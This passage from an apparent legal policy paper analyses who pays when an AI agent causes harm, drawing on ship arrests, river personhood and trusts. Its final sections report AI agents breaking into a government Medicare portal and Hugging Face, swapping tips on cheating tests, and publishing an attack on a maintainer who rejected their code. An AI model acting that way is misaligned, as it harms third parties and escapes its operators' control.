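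Article 3 of the Argentine draft might let the rival reach the broker. A court can disregard a company's separate personality when someone uses the company to break the law or frustrate outsiders' rights, and the claimant does not have to prove intent to defraud or cause harm. This is a considerable advantage over Ohio's bill, whose grounds for veil piercing depend largely on motive. But the draft tells courts to apply the exception restrictively, so an automated company's lack of money might not be enough. Articles 20 and 21 prohibit hidden and nominee members and make them liable without limit, which partly answers LoPucki's worry about secret controllers. However, each company's public file would contain no accounts, so a business dealing with an automated company could not use it to check whether the company had any money.

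Critics quoted by EFE called the proposal a leap into the void that would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity". The text partly supports their concern about compensation, since a thinly funded company could leave victims unpaid. But victims could still sue an automated company, which would have a registered name and an address for legal notices. The rival in the freight case would find such a company more easily than an agent running anonymously on rented servers.

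The bill has moved slowly and was not yet law in late September. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind it, defended it before a Senate committee in June, where it met objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, according to *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026). *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that the bill then stalled until the governing party revived the committee debate in August. Specialists who appeared before the committee that month disagreed about the bill, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026).

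A competing proposal in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also provide for automated companies and DAOs, but would require every company to have at least one identifiable human who is responsible for it. A victim would then have a person to pursue, but whether they could get compensation from that person would depend on how much the person owns and how far their responsibility extends.

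## Claims against a thing: ships, forfeiture and AI assets

Every claim discussed so far requires a person or company that owes the rival money and can pay it. Under maritime law, though, when a ship damages someone's property, the victim can claim against the ship itself, have a court seize it and collect from the sale, even if the owner owes nothing personally. Lawyers call this a claim in rem, Latin for "against a thing". A claim in personam is against a person and can be collected from everything they own.

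### From collision to payment

Suppose a cargo ship belonging to an obscure Panamanian company carelessly hits a barge outside Houston and does $2 million of damage. The barge's owner immediately acquires a maritime lien, a right to be paid from the value of that ship. The barge's owner does not have to register the lien or take possession of the ship, and the lien survives if the ship is sold. The barge's owner can lose the lien by waiting unreasonably long to enforce it.

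To enforce the lien, the barge's owner files a sworn complaint in the federal district where the ship is or soon will be. According to the Federal Judicial Center's guide for judges, *Admiralty and Maritime Law*, a judge reviews the papers without hearing from the shipowner and orders a warrant, and a US marshal then "arrests" the ship by serving the papers on its master and putting a keeper aboard. In the Southern District of California's *Fluence Energy, LLC v. M/V/BBC Finland* (2021), safety problems kept the marshals from taking control of the ship, so they posted the warrant on it and made sure it stayed in port.

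The shipowner has to post security or risk losing the ship. If the two sides cannot agree on an amount, the court sets one that covers the claim, interest and costs. Under the U.S. Code's *Supplemental Rules for Admiralty or Maritime Claims and Asset Forfeiture Actions*, that amount cannot exceed twice the claim or the value of the ship, whichever is smaller. Once the owner posts a bond, the lien moves from the ship to the bond and the ship can sail. An idle ship earns nothing, so a solvent owner has a strong reason to post the bond quickly. The barge's owner still has to prove its case, but if it wins, it can collect from the bond instead of pursuing the shipowner in Panama.

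If nobody posts security within 14 days, the barge's owner must announce the arrest in a newspaper. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule C. In Rem Actions*, anyone who claims to own the ship normally has 14 days from the arrest to assert that claim and another 21 to answer the complaint. The court can order a sale before trial if the ship is deteriorating, if keeping it costs too much, or if the owner takes unreasonably long to get it released. According to Chambers' *Shipping 2025* (2025), the largest creditor or the bank that holds the mortgage usually requests the sale. The buyer takes the ship free of all liens, and the creditors instead have claims against the sale money, which the marshal pays into court.

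The cost of keeping the ship generally comes out of that money first, as Cozen O'Connor's *The Absentee Custodian* explains, and it can be large. In the *BBC Finland* case, the proposed custodian quoted $39,750 plus $5,000 a day, or $339,750 for sixty days, though the Southern District of California asked for clarification because another estimate differed.

Collision victims, the crew and a few others are paid next, ahead of the mortgage lender. Suppose the ship sells for $3 million, keeping it and running the case cost $300,000, and the crew is owed $200,000. The barge's owner gets its full $2 million, and a bank that lent $4 million against the ship gets the last $500,000. If the ship sells for only $1 million, the barge's owner gets $500,000 and can pursue the shipowner personally for the rest.

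This procedure helps most when the owner is hard to sue. An owner who is abroad has to defend the case where the ship is, and an unknown owner has to come forward to get the ship back. An owner can lose the ship even if nobody is personally liable, although arrest reaches only property connected to the claim. Attachment, another kind of seizure, requires the defendant to be personally liable, but it lets a court seize any property of a defendant who cannot be found in the district, even property unrelated to the dispute.

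### Two ships and two compulsory pilots

On July 15, 1863, the British steamship *China*, leaving New York for Liverpool, ran into the brig *Kentucky* just outside Sandy Hook and sank it. The facts were undisputed in the resulting U.S. Supreme Court case, *The China* (1868). New York required foreign ships to take a licensed pilot, the crew obeyed the pilot's orders, and the pilot's gross mismanagement alone caused the collision. The *China*'s owners argued that they should not have to pay for the pilot's wrongs, because the law had forced him on them and he was therefore not their servant.

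The Court agreed that New York had compelled the owners to take the pilot, although two justices disagreed on that point. It held the ship liable anyway. Justice Noah Swayne wrote that a ship's liability came from the commercial customs of the Middle Ages and did not depend on the law of master and servant. The collision had placed a lien on the *China*, and the only question was whether the ship was at fault. He also argued that a claim against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion", because a pilot could seldom pay for a sunken vessel, and the larger the loss, the less likely the victim was to recover it.

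Nearly thirty years later, in December 1892, the French liner *La Bretagne* struck a pier while leaving New York, causing more than $13,000 in damage. A compulsory pilot was again solely to blame. The pier's owner, the Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company, sued the shipping line instead of the ship, because American admiralty courts did not then hear claims for damage on land.

In *Homer Ramsdell* (1901), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the shipping line was not liable. The Court reasoned that an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs because it chose the employee and gives the orders, and the line had not chosen this pilot. The Court stood by *The China*, explaining that it rested on a separate principle of maritime law, which treats the ship itself as the wrongdoer no matter who lawfully has charge of it.

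The *Kentucky*'s owners could therefore recover from the other ship, while the pier's owner could not recover from the shipping line, although a compulsory New York pilot had caused both accidents. Holding the thing itself liable provided a remedy where vicarious liability did not. In 1948 Congress extended that remedy by bringing damage that ships cause on land into admiralty jurisdiction, so the pier's owner could arrest *La Bretagne* today.

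The freight broker's rival is in much the same position as the pier's owner. The broker may escape vicarious liability because its AI agent is not legally an employee, and a claim against the agent alone would be as futile as one against a penniless pilot. With a claim in rem, the court would not need to decide whose servant the agent was.

A legislature would still have to define wrongdoing by software, perhaps by forbidding an agent to use credentials that nobody issued to it. The international collision regulations already address rules of this kind to ships themselves. They require "every vessel" to keep a proper lookout, and a court can apply them without asking what anybody intended.

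### Innocent owners and guilty objects

Maritime law can be much harsher when the government seizes a ship as a penalty. In June 1840, the brig *Malek Adhel* left New York for Guaymas, Mexico, with ordinary cargo and a cannon. Over the next weeks, its captain, Joseph Nunez, stopped and fired at passing ships. After shooting at a Portuguese brig, he charged its captain $20 for the shot. An American warship seized the *Malek Adhel* in Brazil.

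In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the owners lost their ship under an 1819 law against piracy, even though the government admitted that they had neither planned nor authorized the piracy. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the law treated the ship as "the guilty instrument", whatever the owner had done, because this was the only adequate way to suppress such wrongs or compensate the victims. He quoted Chief Justice John Marshall, who had conceded that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" but reasoned that the crew animates the ship and the master speaks for it. The owners got their cargo back because they were innocent and the piracy law did not mention cargo.

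A forfeiture of this kind does little for victims. Under the 1819 law, the proceeds from the *Malek Adhel* went to the United States and the captors, and the Portuguese captain had no share. The government also took the whole ship over a series of petty outrages, while the barge's owner in the Houston example can recover only what it lost.

England had long applied a similar rule to any object that caused a death. A coroner's jury identified and valued the object, such as a horse, a cart or a vat, and the owner paid that sum to the Crown, while the dead person's family received nothing. The forfeited object was called a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", because the Crown was supposed to spend the money on something pious.

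Deodands had largely fallen out of use before juries angry at railway companies began to impose large ones. These included £1,000 on a train after a crash near Reading killed eight passengers on Christmas Eve 1841, though that award failed on appeal. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands, and a companion law gave families a right to sue whoever had wrongfully caused the death. This replaced a payment based on an object's value with compensation from a company for the family's loss. The railway precedent suits AI better than the *Malek Adhel* does, because the railways, like most businesses that use AI agents, were solvent and easy to find.

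### Is the ship really a wrongdoer?

Critics of claims in rem have long objected that a ship cannot do wrong. Judge Learned Hand called it a fiction that a ship could be liable when its owner had no duty, and said a fiction was no good reason to take one person's property to pay for another's wrong. Several federal appeals courts have also criticized the idea, but the Supreme Court has not overruled *The China*.

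The objection is strongest for people who had no connection with the accident. Because the lien follows the ship, someone who buys it in good faith can lose it over a collision they never heard of. Forfeiture can be similarly unfair, but since 2000 Congress has protected owners under most federal civil forfeiture laws if they did not know about the illegal conduct, or did everything reasonable to stop it after finding out. Shipowners have no such defense to a collision claim.

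Swayne's practical argument is a better justification than the fiction. Somebody has to bear the loss, and the shipowner chose to send the ship to sea, profits from the voyage and can insure it. But this supports making the owner liable, which a legislature can do without pretending that the ship did anything. Britain did this in the Pilotage Act 1913. English courts had held that a ship was not liable for a compulsory pilot's fault if its owner was not liable, which left victims with only the pilot to sue. The Act made the owner liable as if the owner had chosen to take the pilot.

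Claims in rem still have practical advantages over the British solution because they secure money before trial and put the victim ahead of the bank. A personal claim against an owner with no other assets does neither.

### What could a court seize?

Leibo and colleagues rely on ships as a leading precedent for AI personhood. They argue that ships are mobile and dangerous while their owners are often distant or hidden behind shell companies, and that the same will be true of many AI agents. Under their proposal, a court could seize an AI agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software. The comparison of owners is fair, but the comparison of assets is much weaker. A ship is valuable, is in only one place at a time, and has to enter a port to earn money. In the freight case, nothing a court could seize from the agent has all three features.

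The obvious candidate is the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. The developer owns them, and the broker pays to use them. The weights of a leading model are worth far more than $2 million, so an order to stop running them would probably persuade the developer to post a bond within hours. But the order would also cut off thousands of other businesses that use the model, as if a court had arrested every ship built from the same plans because one of them hit a barge.

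Seizing only the copy that ran the broker's agent would be fairer, but it would be as useless as the Roman remedy of surrender, since another copy could replace it at once. A lien on that copy would also be easy to escape. A maritime lien ends when the ship is completely destroyed, according to Blank Rome's *Maritime Law Primer*. Few owners would sink a valuable ship to escape a $2 million claim, but an owner loses nothing by deleting one copy of a model if there is another. Leibo and colleagues recognize this problem, comparing a sanctioned agent that clones itself to an owner who abandons an indebted company and starts a new one.

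Computing hardware is more like a ship, since a server with eight advanced AI chips can cost several hundred thousand dollars and cannot copy itself. But it usually belongs to a cloud company that knew nothing about the freight broker's instructions. The agent's work may also have moved among dozens of machines while they served other customers. Seizing those machines would repeat the unfairness of the *Malek Adhel* on a larger scale, and it would be hard to show which one was used to commit the wrong.

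Money is the easiest thing to seize. Rule C covers intangible property, and a court can require whoever controls it to explain why they should not deposit it with the court. If the broker gave its agent an account holding $40,000 to book trucks, a judge could order the bank to freeze it. This would not be unfair to a stranger, because the money belongs to the broker, but the $40,000 would cover only 2 percent of the rival's loss.

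A cryptocurrency wallet is harder to seize because anyone with its private key, a kind of password, can move the money. If an exchange holds the key, the court can treat the exchange like a bank. If the only key is in the agent's memory, a court order has no effect until someone extracts the key. Once officials control a wallet, ordinary in rem procedure works well. In October 2025, federal prosecutors filed a forfeiture case against about 127,000 bitcoin that the government already held, then worth about $15 billion.

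Some software might not count as property. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not use its sanctions powers against certain blockchain programs that nobody could alter or remove, because no one could own them and so they were not property under the sanctions law. A judge might reach the same conclusion about a program that runs beyond anyone's control, though not about the money it holds.

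Leibo and colleagues also suggest requiring AI agents to hold a registered title to do business, so that a court would have something to seize. Losing the title would stop an agent from trading lawfully, but the rival would be paid only if somebody wanted to buy the title. New York taxi licenses once sold for more than $1 million each because the city strictly limited their number. If any broker could register a new agent for a small fee, a seized title would be worth no more than the fee.

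### Making the device work

American law does not currently let the rival seize any of these things in rem, because Rule C requires a maritime lien or a federal statute and the freight case involves neither. The U.S. Marshals Service's *Summons, Complaint and Warrant of Arrest In Rem* similarly describes private parties using these warrants to enforce maritime liens and federal agencies using them for forfeitures. Federal law allows the government to forfeit property used in computer crimes, but somebody must have committed the crime, and no human in the freight case intended one.

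Congress has created one claim in rem for the internet. Under a 1999 law, a trademark owner who cannot find or sue the person behind an infringing domain name can sue the name itself in the district where the company that registers or manages it is located. The court can cancel the name or transfer it to the trademark owner, but it cannot award damages in that action. A similar law could let courts shut down an AI agent whose operator is hiding. Compensating victims would require an asset worth more than a domain name usually is.

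A legislature could ensure that such an asset exists by requiring security before any harm occurs. Shipowners can choose to file a general bond with a court to cover later claims against a ship there, so that new claimants cannot keep it in port. A statute could require a $2 million bond or insurance policy for any agent that can act on other people's computer systems. The rival would then claim against the bond or policy, and the broker's finances would matter much less.

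The legislature could also give people harmed by an AI agent a lien on the assets of the business that used it, ranking ahead of the business's lenders, as a collision victim's lien on a ship does. Suppose the freight broker fails with $1 million left, all of it pledged to a bank that lent $3 million. As an ordinary creditor, the rival would get nothing. With the lien, it would get the $1 million. Banks would object, but unlike the rival they can protect themselves by charging more or refusing to lend.

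Neither reform has to make the AI agent a person, because each attaches a claim to property someone else owns or to a bond someone else has paid for.

### Would the exclusion statutes forbid it?

The exclusion statutes should not prevent claims of this kind, because courts regularly hear in rem cases against things that are not legal persons, such as cash, cars and houses. Chapter 63G-32 of the Utah Code denies personhood to inanimate objects, land and real property along with AI. If hearing a case against a thing meant recognizing it as a person, Utah's courts could no longer hear forfeiture cases against cash, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

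The US Supreme Court's account of in rem cases in *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977) supports this reading. The Court explained that power over a thing is shorthand for power over people's interests in it. A judge who orders the sale of an AI agent's assets would therefore be deciding what the broker loses, without deciding that the agent owes anything.

A defendant in Utah would have one respectable argument against this. Utah defines legal personhood to include a person's "obligations", and the language of American maritime law often gives ships obligations. The Federal Judicial Center describes a "fiction of 'personification'" under which a vessel has a legal personality and can be liable for its own torts. If a Utah judge adopted that fiction for AI without new legislation, they would arguably be recognizing an AI system's obligation, which the statute forbids.

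A new statute could avoid the problem by giving anyone harmed by an AI agent's operation a lien on the money and property that its operator committed to it. That wording places no obligation on the agent, and it would also work in Idaho, North Dakota and Tennessee. Idaho's criminal code separately abolishes deodands, but a lien that compensates a victim is not a forfeiture to the state.

Section 1357.08 of Ohio's pending bill is more of a threat, because it would void attempts to hold an AI system liable. American maritime law bases a claim in rem on the liability of the property itself, so a defense lawyer could argue that the bill forbids any similar claim against an AI system. But a lien on the broker's account should survive. The bill treats an AI system's assets as belonging to the person responsible for it, so a court could enforce the lien without holding the system liable.

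A harder case would be an AI-steered freighter sinking another vessel on Lake Erie, off the Ohio shore. Under *The China*, the victim could arrest the freighter if it was at fault, no matter who or what was steering. The shipowner might reply that Ohio law voids the claim because the real wrongdoer was an AI system. In 1868 the U.S. Supreme Court expressly left open whether a state could exempt ships from liability for a pilot's fault. Today the victim would have the better argument, because the claim is against the ship and not its software. Federal maritime law also generally prevails over a state law that would defeat a maritime lien.

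## Rivers and other natural entities: personhood with a guardian

Several legislatures and courts have made rivers and lakes legal persons and appointed humans to act for them, whereas a court that seizes a ship treats it as somebody's property. An AI agent could have the same arrangement as a river. The freight broker's rival could then sue the guardian, and a fund would let the guardian pay any damages.

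The idea goes back to *Should Trees Have Standing?*, a 1972 article by the American law professor Christopher Stone. Stone proposed that courts appoint guardians for natural objects, as they do for people who cannot manage their own affairs. Damages from polluters would go into a trust fund for the object's benefit. Because rivers also drown people and flood fields, Stone suggested that the victims might collect from the same fund. Lawmakers have been much more interested in giving natural objects guardians and protection than in making them liable for harm.

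### New Zealand's Whanganui River

New Zealand has worked out this kind of personhood in the most detail. Its *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled a long dispute between the Crown and the Māori people of the Whanganui River. Section 14 makes Te Awa Tupua, the whole river from the mountains to the sea, a legal person with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities" of one.

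An office called Te Pou Tupua serves as the river's "human face". Two people hold the office for three-year terms. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other. The office-holders must act in the river's interests. They speak for it, manage its land and publish audited accounts.

The river owns the parts of its bed that the Crown used to own, though not the water or the fish. It also has a fund to support its health, worth NZ$30 million according to the NZ Herald. The guardians must give out the Crown's contribution through a competitive process, but they may spend the income, and money from other sources, on their own work.

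The liability rules offer less to anyone the river harms. The two guardians are not personally liable for what they do in good faith within their role. Their office is responsible for the river's liabilities, but on land that came from the Crown, the river is not liable for contamination, structures or authorised activities that predate the transfer, or for public access and navigation. The Crown keeps any existing liability for the contamination, structures and activities, but the Act does not assign liability for access and navigation to anyone else. A kayaker hurt on the river could usually claim from New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme, whatever the river's legal status. The scheme does not cover a wrecked boat, so the boat's owner would have to find someone else at fault.

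If the office owed NZ$2 million on a claim outside the exceptions, it could not sell or mortgage the riverbed to pay, because the Act forbids both. If the whole NZ$30 million were still in the fund and earned 4 percent, the income would be NZ$1.2 million a year, and the guardians have other uses for it. When the office cannot meet a liability connected with the former Crown land, it must notify two ministers and the trustees who represent the Whanganui tribes. They may agree to help, but none of them has to pay. Parliament gave tax revenue more protection by making the river and the office each liable for the whole of any tax due.

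### Who pays when the Ganges floods?

On March 20, 2017, the day New Zealand's Act received royal assent, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand also made the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. Law Web's *Whether Ganga and Yamuna Rivers are juristic person?* (2017) reprints the judgment, which gave the rivers "all corresponding rights, duties and liabilities of a living person".

The judges relied on earlier rulings about Hindu idols. Indian courts have long treated a consecrated idol as a legal person that owns property and acts through a human manager, called a shebait, much as a child acts through a guardian. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that an idol could be taxed through its shebaits. The High Court added that Hindus revere both rivers and that half of India's population depends on them. It thought the rivers were in danger of disappearing and that this called for extraordinary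 measures.

The comparison with idols is incomplete because an idol can pay tax from property its worshippers have given it, whereas the judges gave the rivers no property or fund. They named three officials as guardians: the director of the programme for cleaning up the Ganges, Uttarakhand's chief secretary (its most senior civil servant) and its advocate general (its chief lawyer). In their order, the judges did not limit the guardians' liability or specify whose money would cover the rivers' liabilities.

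The choice of guardians was also odd. In the same judgment, the court rebuked Uttarakhand and a neighbouring state for failing to cooperate in managing the Ganges, calling this failure "a sign of non-governance". It then entrusted the rivers to two of Uttarakhand's own officials. If the rivers had a claim against Uttarakhand, one of those officials, the advocate general, would have had to act for both sides. Pursuit's *Will giving the Himalayas the same rights as people protect their future?* noted that it was unclear how much support or independence such guardians would have.

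Uttarakhand appealed, asking whether flood victims could sue the chief secretary for damages and whether the state would have to bear the cost, according to HuffPost India (2017). The state also objected that the rivers flow through other states, Bar and Bench reported. India's Supreme Court stayed the order on July 7, 2017, less than four months after the High Court made it. The stay suspended the order without deciding whether it was right, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have decided the appeal since.

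The state's fear for its chief secretary was probably exaggerated. A flood is a legal wrong only if somebody had a duty to prevent it. The High Court also quoted a textbook explaining that the acts of an idol's representative bind the idol and not the representative, so the guardians would not normally owe the rivers' debts. But the victims could then claim only from a river with no assets. The state had identified a real gap in the order, even if it was mainly worried about its own budget.

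In July 2026 another Indian court avoided the problem of who pays a river's debts. The Madras High Court's *Sivanupandian v District Collector* (2026) concerns the Tamirabarani, a river into which mourners throw clothes and slippers during rites for the dead. As Subramaniam and Singhal explain in *A river became a deity and a person between two hearings*, the court made the river a person only for the purpose of its right not to be polluted. In the terms of Kurki's bundle theory, the court granted the river one passive incident but not the capacity to be liable, so the river cannot have debts.

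### A Spanish lagoon and an American lake

Spain's law on the Mar Menor, a badly polluted saltwater lagoon in the southeast, also does not address debts. More than 600,000 people signed the petition that led to Law 19/2022, which makes the lagoon and its basin a legal person with rights to exist and to protection, conservation and restoration. A committee of officials and residents represents it, alongside a monitoring commission and a panel of scientists. Anyone may go to court in the lagoon's name and recover the cost of the case if they win. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the law in November 2024.

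Letting anyone speak for the lagoon makes sense when the lagoon sues, because a single timid or underfunded guardian cannot block a good claim. It would not work for a defendant, because a plaintiff such as the freight broker's rival needs one address for the court papers and one person with authority to settle. The Spanish law also gives the lagoon no duties and makes those who damage it pay, so the law did not have to provide any money for claims against the lagoon.

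Voters in Toledo, Ohio, went further in February 2019, when they added the Lake Erie Bill of Rights to the city's charter. In 2014, toxic algae in the lake, fed largely by farm runoff, had left about half a million people without safe tap water for three days. The new law gave the lake a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve", and let the city or any resident sue to enforce it. Businesses and governments that violated the right would be strictly liable for the cost of restoring the lake. A corporation that broke the law would also lose its own status as a person, to the extent that this status interfered with the lake's rights.

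A family farm sued the next day, fearing that fertilizing its fields could bring ruinous claims. In *Drewes Farms v. City of Toledo* (2020), federal judge Jack Zouhary struck down the entire measure. Zouhary found it unconstitutionally vague, because a farmer could not tell how much fertilizer would violate the lake's rights, and also held that a city could not regulate a lake that extends far beyond its borders. Zouhary had earlier refused to let the lake join the case through the measure's campaigners, so the city alone defended it.

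The vagueness concerned other people's duties, not the lake's personhood, although the decision is sometimes treated as a defeat for nature's personhood. Zouhary could have reached the same result if the charter had banned "harming Lake Erie" and said nothing of the lake's rights. A law imposing liability for what AI agents do would have the same defect if it banned "harmful autonomous conduct", but not if it banned using credentials that nobody issued.

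### What carries over to an AI agent

Lawmakers made these rivers and lakes persons mainly to protect them. *Creating legal rights for rivers* includes the right to sue in legal personhood, and that is the valuable right for a river because pollution can ruin it without injuring anyone who is entitled to go to court. The accountability argument for AI personhood depends instead on others being able to sue the AI agent. The freight broker's rival can already sue in its own name for its $2 million, but it lacks a defendant who clearly owes the money. Even if personhood works for rivers, that is weak evidence that it would help with AI agents.

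For AI agents, the guardianship design used for rivers and other natural entities is more useful than the legal personhood that comes with it. The design has three parts: a named guardian, a dedicated fund and a limit on what the guardian owes. All three would need changing for AI agents.

New Zealand's guardians must act in the river's interests. If an AI agent's guardian had the same duty, it would have to defend the fund against the rival's claim. A guardian meant to improve accountability should owe its duties to the people the agent might harm. It would keep the agent's logs, accept court papers, stop the agent when necessary and pay valid claims. American bankruptcy law already has a similar role. When a bankrupt asbestos company sets up a trust under the special rules for such cases, the court must appoint a representative for people who may fall ill later.

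An AI agent's fund would also need a different purpose. The Whanganui fund exists to improve the river, and creditors cannot take the river's land. A fund for an AI agent would have to hold cash or insurance available to pay claims.

The limit on liability needs the most care. Good-faith immunity is reasonable for two people who take on a public office and do not profit from the river. But the freight broker profits from its agent, and if it could name itself as guardian and owe nothing beyond the fund, it would be better protected than it now is by a thinly funded subsidiary. An independent guardian could safely have immunity as long as the broker stayed liable.

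Suppose the broker had set aside $500,000. If the fund is additional to the broker's own liability, the rival can collect $500,000 from the guardian and pursue the broker for the other $1.5 million. If the fund replaces the broker's liability, the rival loses that $1.5 million even though the broker has the money.

### Could a trust do the same job?

A trust could supply all three parts without making the agent a person. The broker would transfer $500,000 to a trustee, such as a bank, with instructions to pay people whom the agent harms. The trustee would legally own the money and would be the one to sue. The broker's other creditors generally could not take the fund in a later bankruptcy, as long as the broker had properly given it up.

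The law also limits trustees' personal liability. Utah, North Dakota and Tennessee have adopted the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that lets a victim sue a trustee in that role and collect from the trust's assets. The trustee has to pay for a tort with their own money only if they were personally at fault. New Zealand's guardians have similar protection.

Pets already benefit from trusts without being legal persons, as Liebman notes. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the owner or a court can appoint someone to enforce the trust on the pet's behalf.

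A trust exists only if somebody chooses to create it, and a broker has little reason to set aside $500,000 for strangers. Just as a legislature could make a bond compulsory, it could require any business that runs agents on other people's systems to name a guardian and pay into a fund. It could define which harms qualify by borrowing the comparison with human conduct in Rhode Island's bill.

The four exclusion statutes should not prevent any of this, since the trustee owns the money and owes the payments. Personhood would only let the agent own the fund itself. A human or a company would still have to manage the account and answer the rival's lawyers, so the rival would gain very little.

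### What the broad exclusions lose

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah exclude nature, animals and AI together, although the reasons for excluding them differ. The main worry about AI personhood is that businesses could cheaply create artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. That worry does not apply to the Great Salt Lake, which cannot be duplicated to avoid a debt or moved to another state. The worry about personhood for a lake is that its guardian might claim water that farms and cities upstream depend on. Because the exclusions were combined, legislators had to vote on them together even if they found only one of these arguments persuasive.

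Utah also ruled out the Great Salt Lake as a possible plaintiff. Members of Save Our Great Salt Lake told legislators that personhood could help get water to the shrinking lake, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*. Writing for the Earth Law Center, which campaigns for the rights of ecosystems, Debele argues in *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence* that courts already balance competing rights, such as free speech and religious freedom, and could do the same for nature. Ecuador probably has the most developed law on nature's rights, but mining continues there, as does litigation over it.

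Defenders of Utah's law reply that other legal tools can protect nature. Representative Norm Thurston told a committee that giving these entities a person's rights would create "a whole morass of problems", and that personhood was "not the right tool". They have a point, since a legislature can restrict how much water people divert, or buy water for the Great Salt Lake. In 2025 a state judge also allowed environmental groups to proceed with a lawsuit arguing that Utah holds the lake in trust for the public, a theory that does not require the lake to be a person. But these tools depend on either a willing legislature or a plaintiff whom the courts will hear, so a guardian would be most useful when both are missing.

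The same reply is much stronger for AI agents. Strict liability, a compulsory bond or a trust can give the rival everything it would want from an AI defendant, and the rival can bring its own case.

Legislators can easily treat AI and natural entities separately. Tennessee's definition excludes only AI, software and machines. In 2019, after Toledo's vote, Ohio barred nature and ecosystems from suing in its main trial courts without mentioning AI. Utah could divide its list in the same way. Giving the Great Salt Lake a guardian would not make it harder for the rival to collect from the broker.

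## Agents whose operator is unknown, gone or unable to pay

In the freight case as first described, the rival knows who the broker is, and the broker has $5 million. If either fact changes, the argument for AI personhood becomes much stronger, because the rival may have nobody worth suing. The broker might have hidden its identity, or dissolved while its agent kept running. The agent might have copied itself to a computer the broker does not control. Or the broker might be easy to find but have no money.

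An exclusion statute stops a court from treating the agent itself as the defendant. Whether this leaves the rival worse off depends on who else could be held liable for the agent's actions, such as its developer, the company hosting it or the company handling its payments.

### Incidents with a known company behind them

Most documented incidents involve a solvent, well-known operator. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so it was clear whom to pursue.

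But Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, began investigating only after OpenAI told it. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, while reviewing old test and training runs. It emailed the agency 83 days after the breach, on September 10, using an address for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email nearly 36 hours later.

In another case, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming site, where they swapped tips on cheating in tests (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). A group of independent researchers had to trace the agents to OpenAI, using account names and visits from the company's network. According to SiliconANGLE, the first of those visits was on June 21 and the editing ended the next day. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, and the company confirmed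 it only after Reuters reported it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to a regulator within 15 days, but the regulator might not tell the victim.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic's models also reached real systems that month. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. A victim might have to sue two companies that blame each other, but it could identify both.

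The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* concludes that nobody can yet say who is liable for such break-ins. That fairly describes the legal rules, since no human ordered the intrusions. However, the operators are known, so a legislature could settle the question by requiring them to pay.

These incidents are weak evidence of how often an operator cannot be found. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its own models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. AI companies reported all of these themselves, so the list would probably miss an agent that nobody claimed. METR also warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. In September, OpenAI was still notifying other parties its models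 had affected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

### An operator nobody can name

The best-documented case of an unknown operator began in February 2026, when an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him. Shambaugh recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. He called the agent "untraceable" and asked for rules that would tie agents to their operators.

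The operator later came forward anonymously. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said their messages to the agent were usually five to ten words long. The agent had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator kept it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent acted without direction, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a human had posed as an AI.

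American plaintiffs can sue an unknown defendant as "John Doe" and ask a judge to order other companies to identify the defendant. In Shambaugh's case, GitHub might have an email address for the agent's account, and the host of its virtual machine and the model companies might have payment details. Judges usually require stronger evidence before unmasking an anonymous speaker than before unmasking a suspected hacker, so the freight broker's rival should get such an order more easily than Shambaugh would. The rival's own logs would lead to a rented server, and the server's host would have details of a payment card that could be traced to the broker.

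That search fails if the operator used a stolen card, or ran a freely downloadable model on a private computer and hid the connection. The host and the card company may also be able to help identify the operator, but they are much less likely to have to pay the rival damages. Federal law protects websites from most claims over what their users post, and a company that rents out a server is not usually negligent just because a customer misused it. The rival could sue the developer for a defective design without identifying the operator, but it would first have to find out whose model the agent used.

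Nobody knows how common such cases are. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute described an agent that had used fake identities, but did not say whose it was. AAP reported that an outside researcher thought it was Anthropic's, and that Anthropic was asking the institute for details. The institute presumably knew whose agent it was and did not disclose it, so this is not an example of an untraceable agent.

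### An agent that outlives its owner

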